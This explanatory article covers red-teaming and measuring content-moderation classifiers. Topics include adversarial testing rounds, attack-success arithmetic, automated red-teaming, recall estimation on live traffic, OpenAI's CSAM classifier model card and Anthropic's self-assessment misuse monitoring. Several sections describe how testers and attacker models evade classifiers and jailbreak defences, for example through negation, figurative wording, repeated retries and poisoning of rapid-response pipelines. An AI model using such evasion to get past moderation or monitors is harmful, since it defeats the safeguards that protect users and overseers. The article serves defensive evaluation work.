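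People write differently when they are trying to beat a classifier. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers for offensive messages, and separately for offensive messages that a classifier would mark as safe. In a comparison of 100 messages of each kind, profanity appeared in 13% of the ordinary messages and none of the adversarial ones. The adversarial messages had more negation (23% against 12%) and more figurative language (19% against 11%). A team that only asked for offensive messages would have collected too little of the content its classifier handled worst.

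### What a success rate measures

Testers choose inputs because they expect the classifier to fail on them, so their success rate doesn't estimate its error rate in ordinary use, and the two can differ greatly. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, built a classifier to filter out story sentences in which a character gets hurt. Contractors needed 20 minutes on average to write an injury that the first version missed, but on ordinary machine-written sentences, with a very strict threshold, the same version missed only 2 of 2,447 injuries.

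The rate also depends on what counts as one trial. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes a test in which 127 people tried to make OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini disobey its higher-priority instructions. They succeeded on 36% of tasks but only 1.5% of attempts, because they made about 33 attempts per task. If every attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 33 would be

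$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^{33} \approx 39\%$$

which is close to the 36% they measured. After further training, the rates fell to 12% of tasks and 0.4% of attempts, even though the testers tried harder. This test was about following instructions rather than classifying content, but the arithmetic is the same for a classifier.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates are invalid because the rates depend on the testers' goals, the number of tries and the rule for judging success. Comparing rates based on different rules is like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. A team can still learn a lot from success rates if the same testers attack the old and new classifiers under the same conditions.

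### From one failure to a tested change

When a tester reports a failure, someone else should first check the label. Testers have an incentive to submit borderline cases, and Ziegler's team noticed that contractors did this more as the classifier improved. The team had two other contractors label each submission, with a third to settle disagreements.

The next step is to find the cause. Markov and colleagues used software that removed text from training examples until the classifier's score fell below 0.8. This cut the average example from 722 characters to 16, leaving roughly the part the high score depended on. The team estimated that about 97% of these fragments really were unsafe. The rest revealed several problems. Full stops contributed to some scores, and some fragments were almost as long as the original example, which suggested the model had memorised it.

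The team also found the "all immigrants" shortcut by removing words. The training examples with that phrase came from HateCheck, a test set in which most cases are hateful, so training on it probably helped create the shortcut.

OpenAI's staff found other shortcuts by trying inputs themselves before each release. The word "black" raised scores for hate and violence even in "I hate black cats!" The "#" symbol also raised hate scores, probably because many hateful training examples came from collections of tweets. The team responded by adding paired synthetic examples and changing the mix of training sources.

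Removing words can explain a false alarm but not a miss, because a missed input has no high score to trace back to particular words. For a miss, developers can change one thing at a time and see whether the score rises. Suppose the message about closing time came from a stranger after an argument. If replacing the argument with a friendly chat makes no difference to the score, the classifier is not using the conversation. Adding more examples of the message alone would then only train it to flag questions about closing times.

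Once the developers know the cause, they write variants, each with a contrast case. In these invented examples, the violating messages all follow an argument with a stranger, and the classifier's input includes the argument.

| Use | Violating | Contrast case |
|---|---|---|
| Training | "You close at nine and walk home alone, don't you?" | "You close at nine, don't you? I'd like to collect my order." |
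| Training | "So you take the 8:15 train every day." | "Do you take the 8:15 train? It's cancelled today." |
| Testing | "The blue car behind the bakery is yours, isn't it?" | "Is the blue car behind the bakery yours? You left the lights on." |

The test pair uses a different idea from the training pairs, which avoids leakage.

After retraining, the team reruns the test sets for every category and counts regressions as well as corrections. They then search again, preferably with new testers, for patterns the classifier still misses.

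### What repeated rounds achieved

Dinan's team ran this cycle for three rounds on single messages. Testers could win up to five points, one for each offensive message that the classifiers missed, and had two tries at each point. In a fourth round, they wrote replies within a conversation. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, ran four rounds on hate speech with 20 trained annotators, who wrote about 10,000 entries per round, including both hateful and permitted content. From the second round, half the entries were small edits meant to change the correct label.

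| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive messages: points won by testers, out of 5 | 4.56 | 2.56 | 1.60 | 2.89 |
| Hate speech: entries the classifier got wrong | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |

These figures reflect changes in the testers and their task as well as changes in the classifier. Annotators in the hate speech study became more skilled, for example, which would hide some of the classifier's improvement. Running different versions on the same inputs gives a fairer comparison. In the third round on offensive messages, 83% of the testers' submissions got past the original classifier, but only 19% got past the version retrained on data from the first two rounds.

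Ziegler and colleagues handled the problem by randomly assigning each contractor a classifier for the day, without telling them which. After three rounds of training on different kinds of failure, the average time to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes for contractors using a tool that suggested changes. In a smaller experiment without the tool, it rose from 20 to 44 minutes. This is the strongest evidence of the three that failures really became harder to find.

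Vidgen and colleagues also tested each version on held-out entries from every round, which shows what each round of training added. The scores below are macro F1.

| Training data | Score on round 1 entries | Score on round 4 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 44.8 | 60.9 |
| Plus round 1 | 90.2 | 60.9 |
| Plus round 2 | 91.4 | 74.8 |
| Plus round 3 | 92.0 | 76.0 |

Training on the first round's data doubled the score on that round's entries but didn't improve the score on the fourth round's. A team that tested only on the first round would have thought the problem nearly solved. The second round's data improved scores much more widely. It was the first to include contrast cases, and its annotators had also received a list of known weaknesses to explore. But the researchers also gave this data 100 times its normal weight in training, so it's hard to say which change mattered most.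 The third round's data added about one point, which could be chance.

The gains also varied by type of hate. In the last three rounds, the threats annotators wrote fooled the classifier only about 18% of the time. For subtle or implicit abuse, the rate was 40%, then 54%, then 45%.

The classifier's accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% with public data to 95% in the final version, which did about equally well on hateful and permitted cases. After one round, it caught 91% of the hateful cases but got only 67% of the permitted ones right, a lower share than before the round. The benchmark wasn't a fully independent test, because the list of weaknesses given to annotators overlapped with much of what HateCheck tests.

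### Effects on ordinary content

Repeated rounds of red-teaming can make a classifier worse on ordinary content. In the study of offensive messages, F1 on ordinary Wikipedia comments fell from 83.3 to 78.0 over three rounds. Recall rose from 82% to 86%, but precision fell from 85% to 71%, so the classifier flagged many more harmless comments. One likely reason is the lack of contrast cases, since every message the testers contributed was offensive and the permitted examples came from friendly small talk.

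Dinan and colleagues also trained a classifier on the same number of offensive messages from people who weren't trying to evade detection. It kept most of its original performance on Wikipedia comments, with an F1 of 82.1. But on held-out messages from the three rounds, its F1 was only 41.8, compared with 67.6 for the classifier trained on the testers' successes. The adversarial examples clearly helped, although they needed to be paired with better examples of permitted messages.

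The story classifier had no such decline. Each version missed two or three of the 2,447 ordinary injuries and flagged about a quarter of the harmless sentences, a rate that few moderation services could accept. The training may still have helped in ordinary use, but the first version missed only two injuries, so the test was far too small to detect even a halving of the miss rate. Most of the failures that testers found in the final version also occurred in the earlier versions, so most of these were old weaknesses rather than regressions.

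### Why testers need replacing

A classifier can become hard for one group of testers to fool while remaining easy for another. Ziegler's researchers tried different approaches from the contractors and found more blatant injuries that the final version missed. In Dinan's study, the average score rose from 1.60 to 2.89 once testers could use a conversation, because a harmless sentence can be cruel as a reply. Three rounds on single messages had done little to prepare the classifier for this.

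Test sets also need entries by new authors. Vidgen's team found that performance looked high when the same annotators had written both the training and test entries, then dropped when the researchers held out some annotators' work. From then on, people who had written none of the training data wrote about half of each test set. The team also banned templates after annotators began entering the same sentence with different group names, because the classifier learned these easily. Some guard models did much worse on Young's new prompts than on public ones, which is another reason to keep writing new tests.

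### Turning a few failures into many examples

Writing variants by hand is slow, so developers increasingly use language models to write them. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chatbot give harmful replies despite its safety training. They gave the defence as few as one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. They then had a language model generate up to 1,000 similar examples per kind and used these to adapt the defence in five ways.

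They tested the results on new attempts of the same kinds and on altered versions that the defence had not seen.

| Method | Familiar versions | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the guard model | Largest reduction | Largest reduction |
| Generate text-matching rules | Large reduction | Much weaker |
| Train a small classifier on embeddings | Some reduction | Much weaker |
| Show the guard model similar examples | Some reduction | Nearly as good |
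| Add a safety reminder to the prompt | Some reduction | Sometimes better |

Fine-tuning on one example of each kind of attack cut the success rate by 99.6% on familiar versions and 93.6% on altered ones. The text-matching rules did almost as well on the familiar versions but not on the altered ones, much as a blocklist can miss a threat that someone has reworded.

Training on more generated examples greatly reduced the attack success rate. When the researchers fine-tuned the guard model on repeated copies of the original examples, 12% of attacks still succeeded across the two test sets, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of variants. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less. The success rate was around 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest.

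All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests, though fine-tuning had the smallest effect. The researchers had adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate steady, so the gain didn't come only from a stricter setting. But the harmless requests came from the same collection of chatbot conversations the researchers used in training, and filters had already removed inappropriate ones. The test therefore provides little evidence about harmless requests that closely resemble jailbreaks.

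The altered versions also belonged to the same six kinds of jailbreak. Peng and colleagues provide good evidence that training on a few failures can fix a classifier's weakness to a pattern and its close relatives, but they didn't test any kind outside those six. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) later found in *Rapid Poison* that attackers can corrupt such pipelines through the inputs the pipelines learn from.

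### Human and automated testers

Automated red-teaming replaces the human tester with a model that writes inputs, receives the results and tries again. It is cheaper and can make far more attempts. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared the two on a set of security challenges and found that automated approaches usually succeeded more often, especially on tasks that required systematic search. People sometimes did better on those that needed a creative idea.

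A high success rate can come from repeating one trick. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacking model by rewarding it only for success. After 24 updates, its attempts on a given topic were much more alike, and the average distance between their embeddings had fallen to 61–63% of its starting value in three separate runs. Over the same period, its success rate on first attempts rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, so tracking only success would have missed the loss of variety. The study used one pair of models and 26 topics, and in two runs the attempts became more varied before they narrowed, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

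Researchers can also reward variety, but they need to decide which kind. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) distinguishes variety in attackers' goals from variety in content and phrasing. Fifty differently worded requests for the same thing have only the second kind. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) argues that the usual practice of training a single attacker limits coverage of both styles and risk categories.

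*Lost in Localization* (2025) describes red-teaming a moderation classifier in Singapore with two models. One generates test cases, and the other acts as a critic that reads the earlier attempts, judges how authentic they are and asks for new cases from other categories. This could reduce repetition, but only within the categories that the prompt lists.

The list of categories may be incomplete. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), based on interviews with red-teamers, found that some considered their data diverse because it covered every category they had started with. Risks outside those categories went unnoticed. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that automation can't fix this, because searching the listed categories more thoroughly doesn't reveal the missing ones.

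Gaikwad gave a small Llama model 75 harmful requests in English and got no unsafe replies. The same requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog produced 35 unsafe replies out of 375. Software translated the requests and a small guard model judged the replies. No native speakers checked either step, so the true rate is uncertain. Automation let the whole test run in about two hours on a laptop, but a person had to decide to test languages other than English.

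Even very large automated red-teaming systems have gaps of this kind. OpenAI used one to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to attacks, and *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the system was trained less on images, longer conversations and attempts to get around content policies. These areas are important when testing a moderation classifier.

Independent testing matters more when the repairs are automated as well as the attacks. In the system described in *RvB* (2026), one model attacks a content filter and another writes a new rule after each successful attack, then checks the filter on harmless requests. The filter became steadily harder for that attacker to bypass, which could reflect a broad improvement or an accumulation of narrow fixes. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that success rates can't distinguish the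 two without information about the novelty and coverage of the attacks.

Most of this evidence comes from attacks on chatbots, and classifiers may differ in the details. Still, it supports using people to find new patterns and software to explore them. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly recommends tools that generate variations on prompts written by experts. For example, a moderator who has seen a threat about someone's walk home can supply the idea, and a model can turn it into a hundred draft cases for people to check. The team should then report the number of failures it found and how many separate scenario families, categories and languages they came from.

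### When a search finds nothing

A red-teaming round that finds no failures is reassuring only if the testers would probably have beaten a weak classifier. Kaur (2026) makes this precise in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* by comparing how likely the same result would be with a weak system and with a strong one.

Suppose a team of testers would find a failure in 90% of weak classifiers and 10% of strong ones. The team is then nine times as likely to find nothing when the classifier is strong (90% against 10%), so finding nothing is substantial evidence that it is strong. A second team would also find a failure in 90% of weak classifiers, but in 85% of strong ones. It is only 1.5 times as likely to find nothing when the classifier is strong (15% against 10%), so the same result from this team is much weaker evidence.

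A fixed list of prompts gives weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose an acceptable system fails on 1 prompt in 2,000 and an unacceptable one on 1 in 1,000. The acceptable system is only about 1.3 times as likely as the unacceptable one to get through 520 prompts without a failure.

Developers rarely know these probabilities, but they can estimate one of them by giving the same testers an older classifier with known weaknesses, without telling them which version it is. If the testers find nothing wrong with the older classifier either, their clean report on the new one is very little evidence that it works well.

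## Checking category results on live traffic

Live traffic can differ from the inputs that scenario writers and red-teamers choose. If most real threats are longer than the test examples, badly spelled or in the middle of an argument, a classifier that gained ten points of recall on a scenario set may gain only two or three in use. Violations are so rare in live traffic that even a small rise in the false positive rate can produce more false alarms than reviewers can handle.

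User complaints are a poor substitute for measurement. Users can appeal when their harmless posts are removed, but when a classifier misses a threat, the platform usually finds out only if the target or a bystander reports it. A fall in reports could mean that there are fewer threats or that users have given up reporting them.

### Reviewing flagged and unflagged content

A team can estimate precision by reviewing a random sample of flagged content. To estimate recall, it also needs to review a sample of unflagged content and estimate how many violations the classifier missed.

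Outsiders can rarely draw either sample, but Bluesky publishes both its posts and its moderation labels. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, reviewed 1,000 posts that the service had labelled in 2025, about 111 for each of nine labels. They judged 83.7% of the posts harmful.

That figure gives every label equal weight, although the pornography label accounts for about 70% of the posts with these nine labels. The reviewers agreed with all 111 pornography labels they checked. Weighting each label by how often Bluesky used it raises the precision to about 95%, which is a better estimate of how often a label on the platform is right. Neither average shows that precision for the label "rude" was only 50.9%.

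The low figure for "rude" may be partly due to reviewer error, because nearly all those posts were replies and the reviewers saw them without the posts they answered. Across all labels, the reviewers agreed with Bluesky on 90.9% of posts that started a thread but only 71.5% of replies. Reviewers should see the same context as the system they are checking, or they will count some of its correct decisions as mistakes.

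To estimate recall, Singh and colleagues reviewed 1,000 random posts and found 27 harmful ones. Bluesky had labelled 6 of them, a recall of 22%. Because the sample contained so few harmful posts, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 11% to 41%. The ModerationBench study's estimate of 12%, also from 1,000 random posts, falls within that interval.

Most of the posts Bluesky missed belonged under labels that depend mostly on people, such as "rude". It caught none of the 17 posts in that group, but six of the other ten, which belonged under labels it applies mainly by software. Moderators usually see only posts that someone has reported or a system has flagged, so better image classifiers would not have helped with the 17.

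### A weighted estimate

Random sampling wastes most of the reviewers' time when violations are rare. A team can find more misses for the same effort by reviewing a larger share of the posts with higher scores, then correcting its estimates for the uneven sampling. In a hypothetical example, a classifier scores a million posts in a week and flags those at 0.5 or above.

| Score | Posts | Reviewed | Violations found | Estimated violations |
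|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or above (flagged) | 2,000 | 400 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 8,000 | 800 | 40 | 400 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 90,000 | 900 | 3 | 300 |
| Below 0.05 | 900,000 | 900 | 0 | 0 |

The last column multiplies the share of violations in each sample by the number of posts in that band. If band $h$ has $N_h$ posts and reviewers find $v_h$ violations among the $n_h$ they read, the estimated recall is

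$$\hat{R} = \frac{\sum_{\text{flagged}} N_h v_h / n_h}{\sum_{\text{all}} N_h v_h / n_h} = \frac{1{,}500}{1{,}500 + 400 + 300 + 0} \approx 68\%$$

A team that ignored the weights and counted the violations its reviewers found would get 300 out of 343, or 87%. The weights matter because each post reviewed in the third band represents 100 posts, while each flagged post reviewed represents five.

The 68% recall estimate is very uncertain. Finding three violations in a sample of 900 posts from the third band is consistent with anything from about 60 to 880 violations in the whole band. The bottom band adds even more uncertainty. Reviewers found no violations in 900 posts there, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 900, which would mean 3,000 violations across the band's 900,000 posts. Recall could then be as low as 29%. To lower that limit to 300 violations, reviewers would have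 to read 9,000 posts from the bottom band without finding any.

Reading thousands of harmless posts from the bottom band is dull and expensive, but skipping that band would leave out the classifier's worst misses, as it would in a test set. A team can also base each post's chance of selection on its score, and that chance can be small but never zero. Each selected post then counts as 1 divided by its chance of selection.

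Comparing two classifiers takes less work than measuring the recall of either one. The team runs the new classifier silently alongside the old one on the same traffic and reviews samples of the posts that only one of them flagged. If the old one catches $V_{\text{old}}$ violations and the new one catches $V_{\text{new}}$, out of an unknown total $V$, then

$$\frac{R_{\text{new}}}{R_{\text{old}}} = \frac{V_{\text{new}} / V}{V_{\text{old}} / V} = \frac{V_{\text{new}}}{V_{\text{old}}}$$

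The unknown total cancels out, so the team can learn that recall rose by a tenth without knowing whether it rose from 20% to 22% or from 80% to 88%.

### OpenAI's classifier for images of child sexual abuse

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, including AI-generated ones, and offered it free to vetted organisations. Platforms can match copies of known abuse images, but they need a classifier for images that nobody has catalogued.

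OpenAI compared its new detection tool for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the new tool raised an estimated 48% fewer flags and found roughly the same number of abusive images. An image it flagged was therefore about twice as likely to show abuse as one flagged by the existing tool. The figures below are invented, apart from the 48%.

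| | Existing tool | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged images | 1,000 | 520 |
| Abusive images among them | 200 | 200 |
| False alarms | 800 | 320 |
| Precision | 20% | 38% |
| Recall, if 250 abusive images exist | 80% | 80% |
| Recall, if 1,000 abusive images exist | 20% | 20% |

Precision rises by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9, whatever the starting point. Recall stays about the same, so the comparison is not evidence that the new classifier finds more abuse, and it does not show whether recall is high or low. The new classifier is still better at telling abusive images from others, because it raises fewer false alarms without finding fewer abusive images. People therefore review fewer harmless private images and can reach the abusive ones sooner.

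The new classifier and the old tool could also find the same number of abusive images without finding the same ones. For example, the new classifier might find 30 that the old tool missed and miss 30 that the old tool found.

Three companies that were early testers of the classifier reported their own results. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

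These three numbers measure different things. The first is precision at a strict setting. The second depends on the company's rules for banning people as well as on the classifier. The third is recall on one type of content. So the 72% and the 25% don't show that the classifier works three times as well at one company as at the other.

### What the model card added

OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, which describes how a model was trained and tested and where it performs badly. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the main American reporting line for child sexual abuse material, helped OpenAI train and test the classifier on material from past cases.

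In the most worrying result from this labelled test material, the main signal detected about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. It therefore missed images tagged as Black about 2.5 to 4 times as often. If live traffic resembles the test set, abuse of Black children is more likely to go unnoticed.

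Reviewing flagged images could not have revealed this gap, because the images the classifier missed were never flagged. A team also could not realistically find enough abusive images in each group by randomly sampling unflagged uploads. It therefore still needs the labelled set after a classifier goes live, particularly for groups and subtypes that are rare in traffic.

According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the card also discloses that the classifier does worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. The card explains why precision on a held-out test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. ROOST, which makes free safety tools, calls the card the first for a classifier of this kind.

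The outside response was favourable, mostly because so little comparable work existed. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* had counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for this purpose and argued that their makers have little incentive to publish thorough tests. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI with exposing the racial gap and say it should now investigate the cause and show improvement. They add that, without model cards from other developers, nobody can tell whether competing classifiers have a smaller or larger gap.

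Some of this praise is not fully independent. Camille François, who co-wrote the article, works at ROOST, whose review software connected to the classifier on the day of its release. That doesn't affect the detection rates, which are OpenAI's own, but it is a reason to want independent tests. According to ROOST, the card includes a call for shared independent benchmarks, and ROOST has begun research on the accuracy of such tools.

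### Low scores and missing rules

Once a team has found misses in live traffic, it needs to know where in the system each one happened. The Bluesky study examined this for images. Bluesky sends each image to Hive, a commercial service that scores it for about a hundred visual concepts. Bluesky's own software, Automod, then uses fixed rules to turn some of those scores into labels. For example, it applies the self-harm label when the self-harm score is at least 0.96.

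Singh and colleagues took 336 images that Bluesky had labelled and searched 40 million random posts for the most similar unlabelled image to each one. They ran the unlabelled images through Hive and the public version of Automod, which flagged 47. Two reviewers then examined the other 289 and judged 36 of them harmful.

In 22 of the 36 cases, a concept that Automod uses had scored at least 0.55 but below its threshold, so the classifier had partly recognised the content and a lower threshold would have caught it. The gap was typically 0.07 or 0.08 for images of underwear but 0.21 for self-harm, so Bluesky would have to lower the self-harm threshold from 0.96 to about 0.75 to catch half of these self-harm cases. It would first need to check how many harmless images score between 0.75 and 0.96.

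In the other 14 images, none of the concepts that Automod uses scored close to its threshold, but Hive gave scores of 0.80 or more to concepts that Automod has no rule for. One was "general suggestive", with a typical score of 0.98. Lowering the existing thresholds would not catch these images, so Bluesky would need to write a new rule or decide that its policy permits such content.

Neither repair involves retraining the classifier. A team that saw only "36 missed images" might collect thousands of new training examples for a model whose scores had already responded to the content. The team would need new training data or a different model only in a third case, where no score responds to the content.

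The split between 22 and 14 doesn't show how Bluesky's misses divide in general, because the researchers looked only at close look-alikes of content Bluesky had already caught. Harmful images unlike anything in the labelled set could easily be missed for different reasons. The public Automod code dates from 2024, but it reproduced Bluesky's decision for 92.6% of the labelled images, which suggests that the rules have not changed much.

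### A model that assesses its own conversations

Reviewers can't read much of a chatbot's traffic, so developers often use a stronger and more expensive classifier to check a cheaper one. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this with a system called self-assessment. After Claude replies to a user, the system adds a short hidden instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

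Anthropic tested the system on the model Claude Fable 5, using a stronger classifier's verdicts as the reference. With a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of what the stronger classifier had flagged. For high-priority conversations, the figure was 94%. The system has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

The 78% is agreement with another classifier, which can differ a lot from recall. Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful. The stronger classifier also flags 1,000 conversations, but only 800 of those are harmful, so it misses 200 harmful ones. Self-assessment flags 780 of the conversations that the stronger classifier flagged. Its recall could be as low as 58%, if those 780 include all 200 false alarms and it finds none of the harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed. It could be as high as 98%, if the 780 include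 no false alarms and it finds all 200 of the missed conversations.

The comparison would also count any of those 200 extra discoveries as false positives, even though the system's main attraction is that it finds misuse other systems miss. To correct for this, people can review a sample of the conversations where the two disagree, in both directions, and a smaller sample where they agree.

凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, describes an experiment in which Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data for self-assessment. Recall on the missing type hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% to 90% or higher. This is encouraging evidence of generalisation across categories, although Claude had presumably learned what fraud is long before this stage of training.

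According to the same report, self-assessment worked poorly for immediate blocking. Attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could see what triggered a refusal and try again. Anthropic instead uses self-assessment after the fact. It groups each day's flags by organisation and sends accounts with repeated high-priority flags to its safety team. In one case, this exposed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer.

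Grouping flags by account makes a 1% false positive rate much easier to manage. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and a classifier has 78% recall and a 1% false positive rate, only about 7% of its flags are correct. But if errors were independent, an innocent account with 20 conversations a day would get three or more flags on only about one day in 1,000. An account with 20 harmful conversations would get about 16 flags. Errors are probably not fully independent, since someone who teaches computer security might ask similar harmless questions all day, so a person still needs to check the flagged accounts.

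### Learning from documented incidents

Sampling shows how common known kinds of violation are, but reviewers working from a fixed policy may miss harms it doesn't mention. Past incidents are another source of evidence. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 reports of chatbot failures and kept 68 well-documented conversations. They made a safe version of each by rewriting the chatbot's replies, then ran 10 moderation systems on both sets. They also tested three general-purpose models for comparison.

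| System | Harmful conversations flagged | Safe versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 of 68 (12%) | 0 of 68 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 of 68 (49%) | 1 of 68 (1%) |
| Llama Guard, with an attack filter | 29 of 68 (43%) | 12 of 68 (18%) |
| LLM Guard | 52 of 68 (76%) | 35 of 68 (51%) |
| GPT-4o, with RealHarm's categories | 61 of 68 (90%) | 5 of 68 (7%) |

The percentages in the last column are shares of the 68 safe conversations. The paper's "FPR" column shows false alarms as a share of all flags, which gives 40% for LLM Guard instead of 51%.

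Most of the moderation systems would have missed about half of these incidents or more. But more than a third of the incidents involved false information, such as a chatbot calling a Dutch politician a terrorist, and a system without access to the facts can't reliably detect that. Others involved a chatbot embarrassing the company that ran it. OpenAI's service was never meant to catch either kind, so the 12% it caught is weak evidence of its recall on hate or self-harm. GPT-4o had an advantage because it was given RealHarm's own list of harms.

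The test also favoured systems that judge one message at a time. For these systems, a flag on either the user's or the chatbot's message counted as detecting a harmful conversation, but in the safe version only flags on the chatbot's messages counted as errors. A system could therefore get credit for flagging a rude question in the harmful version and no penalty for flagging the same question in the safe one.

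Le Jeune and colleagues warn against using 68 conversations as a quantitative benchmark. They also collected only failures that became public, which tend to be the embarrassing ones. Their approach is more useful for finding gaps. A platform can turn its own incidents, user reports and successful appeals into new scenarios, each with a contrast case, and check which category each scenario belongs to. If a scenario fits no category, the platform needs to revise its policy before working on the classifier.

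### What European law makes platforms report

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation. Under Article 15, platforms that use automated systems must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". The largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language.

The Act doesn't define the error rate, and it doesn't itself require one for each risk category. A platform could report the share of automated removals that it reversed on appeal. That would leave out missed violations and wrongly removed posts whose authors didn't appeal. A single overall figure could also hide a weak category, as it does with Bluesky's "rude" label.

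Platforms must also submit a reason for each moderation decision to a public EU database. According to Singh and colleagues, the most common reason there is "Other violation of provider's terms and services", which doesn't help anyone study a particular category. Bluesky's transparency report for 2025, published in 2026, gives some figures by label. For example, people rather than software applied 8% of the self-harm labels and 18% of the nudity labels. These figures don't measure how many labels were wrong. Outsiders could estimate Bluesky's errors only because they could draw their own samples from its public posts and labels.
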